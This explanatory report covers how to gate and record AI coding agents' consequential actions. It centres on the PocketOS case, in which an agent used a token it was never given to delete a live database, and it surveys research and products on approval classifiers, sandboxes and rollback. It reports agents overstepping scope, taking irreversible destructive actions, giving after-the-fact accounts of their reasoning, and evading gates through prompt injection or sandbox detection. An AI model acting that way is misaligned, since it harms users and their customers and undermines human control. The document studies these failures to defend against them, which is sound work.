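# Deciding which agent actions are consequential enough to gate and record

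## What it means to gate and record an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments as well as write text. Each use of a tool is an action, and a single task can take hundreds of them. Most would do little damage even if they went wrong, but a few can wipe out data or move money. The people who run agents keep control of those few by gating them, which means adding a check that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, or by recording them to examine later. Both take time and resources, so somebody has to set a threshold for how consequential an action must be before it is gated or recorded.

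### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in one request to Railway, and within nine seconds the live database,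 which held customers' bookings, and the backups in the same volume were gone.

On Saturday morning drivers turned up at rental counters that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the missing data about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane.

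The obvious place for a gate was the agent's last action, the request to Railway, because nobody had asked for a deletion. To stop it there, the gate would have had to detect that the request was a deletion. The agent sent it with curl, a general-purpose program for making web requests, and the word that identified it as a deletion, "volumeDelete", was inside the body of the request. A rule that looks for the usual file-deletion commands would have missed it, while one that stops every web request would have caught it but also blocked many harmless requests.

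An earlier gate may be justified, at the point where the agent picked up a credential that nobody had given it for this job. Its authorization (what the user had permitted, including the target and the scope) covered a task in staging. Coding agents read files all the time, so a check on every read would trigger constantly. Checking the *use* of a credential from outside the task looks more practical, though it requires software that can identify which credentials belong to which task.

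Railway could also have put a gate on its own side. Abdelwahab gave the company's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same instruction through the API, the interface for software, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's staff knew of the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay is not strictly a gate, because the request still goes through unchecked, but it allows a mistaken deletion to be undone.

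Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, a single error made with the token could have a very large blast radius, engineers' term for how many systems, people or objects an action can affect if it goes wrong.

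### Where a gate and a record sit

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which a coding agent works. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service. The software around the model, called the harness, runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the turn ends. OpenAI noted that a single turn of its coding agent, Codex, could include hundreds of tool calls.

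The model only produces text. Its proposed action affects a file or database only when the harness carries it out, so a gate belongs between the proposal and its execution. A record can include the proposal, the gate's verdict and the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent software, treats human approval and logging as separate parts of the harness. The logs it describes cover every tool call and link each action to what led up to it. That link matters in the PocketOS case because a log of the final request alone would show what the agent deleted, but not where it had found the token.

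A gate can allow an action, block it, or hold it until a person decides. Recording is a separate choice that can accompany any of these outcomes, and an action can also be recorded without being stopped. Zhou and colleagues find that harnesses combine these elements in several ways. Some ask for approval before every action that might matter. Others let the agent run and stop it only on a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Still others let the agent act and show a person the results before anything becomes final, which suits a draft edit to a document but would not have helped with a deleted volume.

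Watching an agent does not gate it, because the agent can do damage before a person can react. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, reported that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. Crane's own post does not mention this, but nine seconds would have left him little chance to intervene. In September 2026, a different coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). At that rate, a person who needed ten seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 4,000 files.

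A written instruction is not a gate either. The PocketOS agent had standing rules from Cursor and from the company, one of which forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user had asked for them. After the deletion, the agent quoted this rule and listed how it had broken its instructions. Crane presents that text as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain an earlier action composes a plausible account from the conversation. The text does support Crane's conclusion that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", since the rule was in the agent's instructions and the harness still ran the command.

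Ji and colleagues tested whether agents are less likely to act when a mistake could do more damage. They built 69 kinds of software-operations task from documented incidents and tool behavior, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they named the target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. Five combinations of model and harness ran the tasks with no confirmation step. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, so the risk of wider damage made almost no difference. When they acted, they hit a wrong target or went beyond the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Vague targets were the main cause of these errors.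 The share of acted runs that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one. These are not accident rates for everyday use, since many of the instructions were vague by design and several of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but they are a good reason to put the check outside the model.

### What gates and records cost

Checks outside the model are useful, but stopping every action for one would slow the agent down. A gate that asks a person for approval keeps the agent waiting and takes up that person's attention. Fortune (2026) reported that users can require an agent to ask before certain actions, and that some programmers prefer to let it make more decisions alone, partly because this saves time. Reviewers also become less attentive as requests pile up, a problem called approval fatigue. An automatic gate doesn't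 need a reviewer, but it still delays the work each time it blocks a harmless action.

Recording an action adds almost no delay, but it takes storage and can compromise privacy, which can be the more serious problem. The request that deleted the PocketOS database carried the access token in its header, so a word-for-word log would have contained a working credential for the company's whole account. If an agent fetches patients' medical files, the same kind of logging leaves a second copy of those files in the log.

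Gating and recording need separate thresholds because their drawbacks differ. It makes sense to record far more actions than are gated. A file read, for example, is usually worth logging but hardly ever worth an interruption. Conversely, a request for a patient's file might deserve a strict gate and a deliberately thin record, with the time and the requester but none of the contents. A record cannot prevent an action, so it can replace a gate only where somebody will read it in time and can still undo the action, as Railway's customers now can for 48 hours.

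### Two kinds of error

A gate can fail by letting a dangerous action through or stopping a harmless one. The invented counts below are for a gate that has checked 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous.

| | Gate stops it | Gate lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All actions | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate lets through, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops, 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%.

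Only 45 of the 244 actions this gate stops are dangerous, so a reviewer who looks at all of them will find that more than four in five were fine. This happens even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, because the base rate of danger is so low that harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer and the gate equally accurate, about one stop in 45 would be justified. At the same 2% rate, a user is interrupted an average of six times in a task of 300 harmless actions.

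Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The gate in the table judges about 98% of actions correctly, but a gate that never stopped anything would score 99.5% and miss every dangerous action. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because a stricter gate of the same quality misses fewer dangerous actions but interrupts more often. How strict the gate should be depends on how bad a miss would be, and the table counts a lost database and a misdirected email equally.

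### How rare consequential actions are

Real counts are harder to find. The largest in this area comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which outside developers build products on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

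We say "appeared" because Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications. It classified each call using the instructions and conversation that came with it, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In the checks they could make, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. They also had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so Claude judged each call in isolation and would have missed a series of small steps that together amounted to something serious.

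The sample is skewed. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make long series of file edits are heavily represented because the researchers sampled calls rather than deployments. Some calls came from tests. Claude also scored each call for risk from 1 to 10. Among the groups of similar calls that Anthropic lists, planting hidden code that steals access keys had the highest average score, 6.0, though the researchers believe that many such cases were security evaluations.

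The 0.8% figure is evidence that irreversible actions are a small minority of what agents do, but it isn't a base rate of danger. Most emails to customers are irreversible and harmless. An action that could in principle be reversed may still do serious harm before anyone reverses it, as happened to PocketOS's customers.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, its coding agent, experienced users let more sessions run without approvals than newcomers did, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add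 friction without necessarily adding safety. This is persuasive for work that unfolds over minutes, but not for a nine-second deletion, where a person can only usefully intervene before the action runs.

Some actions need a gate, and the proportions suggest that a person could review them. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a task of 300 calls would contain two or three on average, few enough to read carefully if something had already picked them out. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and a gate that made the same guess would have let the request through. The problem is to decide which actions should stop for a check and which should be recorded, when most are harmless and the harmful ones can look the same until they run.

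## What makes an action consequential

People call an action consequential for at least five reasons: it could cause a large loss, it is likely to go wrong, nobody can undo it, it affects many systems or people, or nobody permitted it. An action can raise serious concern for one of these reasons and little for the others, so a gate that checks only one will stop harmless actions and miss dangerous ones. For example, emailing a customer and deleting a live database are both hard to undo, but few people would want the same gate for both.

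### Five properties

The size of the possible loss is the damage an action would do if it went wrong and nobody repaired it. The probability of that loss is the chance that the action goes wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk as a function of both. Reversibility is how fully somebody can restore the earlier state, and how much effort or money that would take.

Blast radius covers both scale and dependency, which *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, treats separately. Scale is the number of people or objects an action touches directly, such as one recipient or all employees. Dependency is how much else relies on the thing it touches. For example, an edit to a company-wide email template changes one file but affects everyone who uses it. Engineers can limit the damage in advance. The Amazon Web Services guide *REL10-BP03 Use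 bulkhead architectures* describes dividing a system into cells, for example by customer, so that a failure in one cell leaves the others running. PocketOS had no such boundary between its live data and its backups.

Unlike the other four, authorization depends on what a person wanted as well as on what the action does. Renaming a file has the same result on disk whether it is what the user asked for or an intrusion.

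The first five of these invented actions each raise a concern in one column only.

| Action | Possible loss | Chance of error | Can somebody undo it? | Blast radius | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the orders table, which has a tested backup | **Large** | Low | Yes | One program | Yes |
| Guess which of six similar drafts to overwrite | Small | **High** | Yes, from old versions | One file | Yes |
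| Email a thank-you note to one customer | Small | Low | **No** | One person | Yes |
| Change the link color across a website | Small | Low | Yes | **Thousands of pages** | Yes |
| Tidy a scratch folder nobody mentioned, keeping a copy | Small | Low | Yes | One folder | **No** |
| Wipe a retired server for good, on request | **Large** | Low | **No** | One server | Yes |
| Read a master password the task doesn't need | **Large** | Low | **No** | **Every system it opens** | **No** |

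Reading the password is the easiest of these to overlook, because it changes nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by reversibility but doesn't grade reads, and a footnote leaves data leaks out of scope. A gate needs to cover reads, though omitting them may be reasonable for a scale of side effects. The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because it had first read a token.

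It is tempting to combine the properties into one score. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a formula from bank lending, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share the bank would lose, times the amount outstanding. For agents it becomes:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity if harm occurs × blast radius

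The formula reduces severity according to how reversible the harm is. Reversibility is the chance that somebody detects the harm times the chance that they can then repair it. If people noticed half of all losses in time, a backup that works nine times in ten would recover only 45% of losses on average. The formula has no separate factor for authorization.

Probability is the least reliable input because harmful actions are rare, which leaves little history to estimate from, and an attacker will try to make that history misleading. Multiplying probability by loss also hides differences that matter when deciding what to gate. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50 million and a certain loss of $500 have the same expected value, but only the first could put a company out of business.

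A score based on a single property can miss how severe an action is. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) measures blast radius by how far apart resources are in a system's structure, so reading a resource and deleting it get the same score. The paper acknowledges this and leaves a severity scale to later work.

### Judging a command by its text

Most gates have to judge an action from its text before it runs. The text is enough for some actions, such as a file edit, which contains the new contents, or a payment request, which names the amount and the recipient. The text of a shell command can leave out much more, because the command can start other programs whose code does not appear in it.

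Programmers use `make clean` to remove files that an earlier build generated. What the command does depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions that anybody working on the project can edit. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where a user asks an agent to remove the build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes a folder that the next step recreates, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's whole history. Because the request and the command are identical, a gate that checks only those two must allow both actions or block both.

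Conversely, many different commands can have the same effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter on command text contributed to the problem. A rule against `rm`, the usual deletion command, does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python from deleting the same file.

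Wu and colleagues built Caper, a gate that runs each command first and then judges what it did. The agent works inside a container, an isolated copy of a computing environment, with the network switched off. For each command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command while tracing its requests to the operating system, and withholds the output from the agent. It condenses the trace into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, reads of protected files such as credentials, and output. A separate language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so it can try something safer.

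SABER, one of two benchmarks used to test Caper, has 682 shell tasks in which the straightforward way to fulfill a development request would leak a credential, delete data, weaken a security control or do similar harm. With Caper, 6.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step and 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. Those six included rule-based and model-based checkers and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier takes over approvals from the user.

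Wu and colleagues built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, by extending tasks from Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the agent is asked to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. Each dangerous task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a false alarm. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the six other systems.

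The twins also made it possible to measure how much the observed effects contributed. The same approving model judged the tasks with different evidence:

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

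Predicting a tool's effects prevented about as much harm as observing them but caused more false alarms, because an approver with only a prediction remained unsure and blocked most of the harmless tools too. A strict gate that works from text can therefore be fairly safe, but its false alarms would soon make users want to switch it off.

Caper has drawbacks that don't appear in the results on the twins. On SABER, the agent finished 48.6% of tasks without harm under Caper and 57.4% with no approval step, because under Caper it gave up or stopped to ask more often. Every SABER task contains a trap, so these figures don't measure how much Caper would interrupt ordinary work. Caper also adds a median delay of a little under four seconds per allowed command, or about 18 minutes over 300 commands. Its results depend on the quality of the approver. With a weaker model as the approver, using observed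 effects cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

The method also works only for effects inside the container. The PocketOS deletion happened on Railway's servers, so a trace would have shown a failed connection but not the lost database. The approver would again have had to rely on the text of the request. Wu and colleagues add that a malicious program could detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until it was outside, and neither benchmark includes such a program.

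### Undoing an action instead of stopping it

If people could reverse every action, they could let the agent work and correct its mistakes afterward. Staging and rollback are two techniques meant to allow this. Staging holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until somebody accepts them, and rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state.

Zhong and colleagues combined the two in YoloFS, a file system named after "YOLO mode", the programmers' term for running an agent without approvals. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay untouched. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a summary of what changed, and the agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and discards or commits them, and only the user can commit.

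The YoloFS evaluation included 11 small tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behavior, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, but the changes were still in staging and the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS asked users to step in 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. For local files, this is better than approving commands one at a time because the user reviews the actual changes, and only once.

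*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for completely reversing an action. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition, because Crane needed Railway's staff to restore the data and his customers had already found their bookings missing.

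Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had another writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the file to its state before the agent's edit. The restore erased the other writer's change in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but when both had changed the same line, the merge left the conflict for a person to resolve.

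Some actions can't be exactly reversed but can be remedied. A refund for a mistaken charge returns the money, though the customer has still gone without it for a while. Database engineers call this kind of remedy compensation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies an old database technique, the saga pattern, to agents. The pattern divides a long task into steps, each with a compensating step where one exists. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, finds that the rarest form of rollback is reversing effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments.

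Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into a five-level scale, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. R1 effects can be undone exactly, R2 effects can be made good at a known cost, and R3 effects can be recovered from only with difficulty. They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use, rating 62% as R0 and 21% as R4. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 ratings this produced, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change and who could repair it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

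Rollback cannot undo a leak, because restoring a file does nothing to the copies other people now have. Even a system designed around rollback, such as YoloFS, therefore needs a gate for secrets. Zhong and colleagues accept this, and YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads a path the user has not yet cleared, such as a private key.

Wu and colleagues compared YoloFS and other systems with Caper, and the results suggest that avoiding harm with YoloFS depends heavily on the agent noticing its own mistakes. Three of the 66 dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks in which the agent reversed something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval step (19.7%), which Wu and colleagues attribute to agents sending credentials that nobody could then take back.

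That explanation is right in principle, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code while the agent without approvals ran in SABER's own software. The breakdown by type of harm doesn't fit the explanation well either, since information leaks were slightly less common with YoloFS (23.9% against 27.2%) but file destruction was more common (27.7% against 14.9%). Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS without its permission requests or the user's final review, so they measured an agent checking itself, which is only part of what Zhong and colleagues designed.

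An action that looks like a read can leak data. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address, which can contain whatever the agent has just read. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of agents, some of them under attack, against several gating rules. A rule that asked for approval before every write would have stopped the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. Also treating web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have stopped the other 11, while asking for approval only nine more times across 1,209 harmless runs. That increase is small partly because the first rule already asked about 1.6 times per harmless run.

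### What the user permitted

None of this shows whether the user wanted the action. Sometimes the instruction itself is unclear about this, as in many of the 2,208 prompts of UnderspecBench, the benchmark Ji and colleagues built for their experiment on vague instructions. Agents that acted did so on the wrong target in 9.6% of runs when the instruction fully named the target, and in 75.1% when it used the vaguest kind of reference, such as "the old one".

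The risk of wider damage barely affected whether agents acted. This risk combined two of the five properties, because the instructions for shared systems described damage that would spread and that nobody could undo. Agents asked questions when several objects matched a description, but hardly more often when the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target, unlike danger alone, gives the agent something specific to ask about.

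Shang and colleagues found a similar weakness. When they rewrote scenarios to remove a review step before execution, 52.3% of previously safe responses became unsafe. Some of that change follows from the definition of safety, since a risky proposal counts as safe only while somebody can still stop it. But it also means that the 20 models tested often failed to become more careful when the review step was removed.

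Whether agents exceeded the necessary scope depended much more on the kind of system than on the wording about risk. They exceeded it in 14.4% of runs involving issue tracking and similar work, and in 77.2% of runs involving infrastructure and monitoring. An issue is a single object, whereas a change to monitoring often goes through settings that many services share. A gate can therefore be stricter for actions that pass through shared controls, without inferring anyone's intentions.

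In other cases the permission is on record and the gate only has to apply it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether automatic gates can do that. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation, such as a refund, and four sets of evidence about permission. In two sets the operation was permitted, and in two it was forbidden, for instance because a manager had withdrawn the agent's authority to issue refunds. A gate that always allowed or always blocked the operation would therefore be wrong half the time. Three security experts independently labeled the 200 cases and agreed on 186 before discussing them.

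Eight gates were tested on 160 of these cases, and their performance ranged from perfect to nearly useless. Alibaba's general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, unsurprisingly, since a refund without permission contains nothing offensive. Neither of the two top models was perfect on a harder set of 1,215 requests from real access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B was still right on 99.1%, but gpt-oss-safeguard refused 174 of 767 lawful requests.

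A count of blocked operations can also make a gate look better than it is. One smaller model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations when it had to give its verdict in a detailed format. But in 58 of those cases it failed to produce a readable verdict, and the software blocked the operation by default. It also completed only ten of the 80 lawful operations. When Jing and colleagues forced its output into the correct format, it still let through no forbidden operations and completed 71 lawful ones. Tests of a gate should therefore count the permitted actions it lets through as well as the forbidden ones it stops.

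These cases are easier than everyday use because the gates were given written evidence about permission and a full description of the operation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-safeguard had only the request and the command, and 62.7% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. A model can judge permission well and still approve a harmful command if it lacks information about the command's effect.

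### Effect alone, or effect against permission

Researchers disagree about whether authorization belongs in the definition of a consequential action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) leaves it out. Its scale grades an action by whether the environment can restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own objects, and whether it gives somebody new access. Formal impact measures, which score how much an action changes the world, also focus on effects. This approach is attractive because software can often observe an effect, and the grade doesn't depend on who asked for the action.

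The best objection is that this kind of gate treats a user's explicit wish like an accident. Somebody who asks an agent to wipe 20 retired servers would have to confirm each one, and would probably stop reading the confirmations after the first few. The gate can also miss a real intrusion if the effect is small. For example, the PocketOS agent changed nothing when it opened a file and found the token.

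Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define the problem relative to permission instead. An operation is "overeager" if it meets two conditions:

1. It is outside the set of actions that the user authorized, explicitly or implicitly.
2. It changes something, or reads from a list of sensitive places such as stored keys and command history.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Deleting the two junk files is fine. Deleting `.env.old` is overeager because it holds the only copy of the company's live credentials. A definition based on effect would also flag that deletion, but it would be harder to apply if the user had named the file and asked the agent to delete it.

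The weakness of this approach is that it depends on knowing what the user authorized, which users seldom write down. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated the permitted scope. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated the scope, but it did in 17.1% of scenarios when that statement was removed. A gate that has to infer the scope from the same short request faces the same difficulty.

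Users can also authorize an action without understanding what it will do. The user who asked for `make clean` didn't know that it would delete the source code. About a third of the SABER tasks are explicit requests for actions that are dangerous given the state of the project. A gate that allowed every explicitly requested action would let all of these through.

The two definitions work better in sequence than as alternatives. Effect is the better test for which actions to check, provided that reading a secret counts as an effect, because a gate can apply it without inferring what anyone wanted. Authorization is the better test for whether to allow the action, because the same deletion can be a disaster in one task and the purpose of another. For a large, irreversible loss, a general request shouldn't be enough, and the gate should ask the user to confirm the exact target and effect. If Crane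 had received such a question, naming the live volume, his decision would have been easy.

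## How current agent products draw the line, and how often they err

Agent developers build these judgments into their products in five main ways. They can stop a fixed list of action types, sort actions into risk tiers, follow rules that the user writes, have a classifier judge each action in context, or let the agent decide when to ask. Most products combine several of these. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began letting a classifier handle approvals in place of the users of their coding agents. Their published tests and one independent test give a fair idea of how such gates fail.

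### Lists, tiers, user rules and the agent's own judgment

The simplest gate is a fixed list of actions that need the user's approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and found that the list depends on the kind of product. Agents that work in a command line ask before they edit files or run commands. Agents that work in a browser usually ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, needs the user's approval at checkout. Some agents don't ask at all. Perplexity's browser, Comet, worked on its own once it had a task. A fixed list is predictable, since the user knows that the agent will ask before every payment if payments are on the list, but it treats a $5 purchase like a $5,000 one and misses any action that nobody thought to include.

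*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 deployed agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent is running. In Cursor, an administrator can choose among four treatments for an action: allow it, allow it with a warning, hold it for extra verification, or deny it. A cruder approach has only two tiers, separated by a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer. Actions inside the sandbox run freely, and an action that would cross its boundary stops for approval. According to the survey, sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%.

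Users can adapt the gate to their work by writing their own rules. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, starts in a restricted mode that asks before every action. When the agent needs wider access, it explains the risk and asks the user to extend its permissions. Users can also write rules in a settings file. These can depend on the values inside a single tool call, so a rule could allow a command on one folder and refuse it on another.

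Many users write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Rules also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent can do, and they found only two systems with any way to narrow it again.

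The simplest design is to let the agent decide when to ask. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports this by letting an agent pass a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. But confidence is a poor guide to danger, so an agent's questions are useful alongside a gate but a poor substitute for one. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and the agents in UnderspecBench hardly asked more often when the stakes rose.

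A classifier is meant to avoid the rigidity of a list and the burden of constant questions. Wang and colleagues, whose survey has a cutoff of April 2026, argue that people remain indispensable here and count no deployed system that automatically checks actions against the user's request. Two products that make this check seem to contradict that count. Claude Code's auto mode was already in use in April 2026, and OpenAI released a similar gate for Codex the same month. Both hand control back to a person when the classifier keeps refusing, so people still have a role, though a smaller one.

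### Codex: reviewing what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those under a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. Anything beyond that needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. The paper illustrates this mode with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

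OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists what goes to the reviewer: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to connected apps that require approval, and browser access to new websites. Requests for Codex to operate an application on the user's computer still go to the user. The reviewer is meant to deny actions such as sending secrets to an untrusted destination, searching for credentials, weakening security in a lasting way, or unrecoverably destroying data. It can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

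The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve, which is doubtful for people who click through many prompts. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. These figures are for the April 2026 version, and OpenAI has since released a newer one. The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not catch Codex deleting the wrong file in a folder it has permission to write to.

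OpenAI uses the same idea in other products, including its always-on agents, called dots. These combine rules that the user sets with a separate check before an agent acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode draws its boundary elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers, which the software applies in order:

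1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because a programmer can review them through version control, the system that keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launch of helper agents, and file operations outside the project.

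According to Anthropic's configuration guide, rules that tell Claude Code to refuse an action or ask about it also take effect before the classifier, so users can be stricter than the default.

The classifier is itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, and it works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run. The few it flags go to a slower, more expensive second stage, where the model receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully and gives the final verdict.

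The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out everything else the agent wrote because that text could mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also strips out tool results because they can carry a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

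When Anthropic tried other inputs, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen inputs, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives the agent's visible messages and the tool results, and can look up missing facts, although it rarely does.

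To reach a verdict, the classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it out, for example by overwriting a project's history or deleting cloud storage in bulk
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting what the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an outside source or a credential it went looking for
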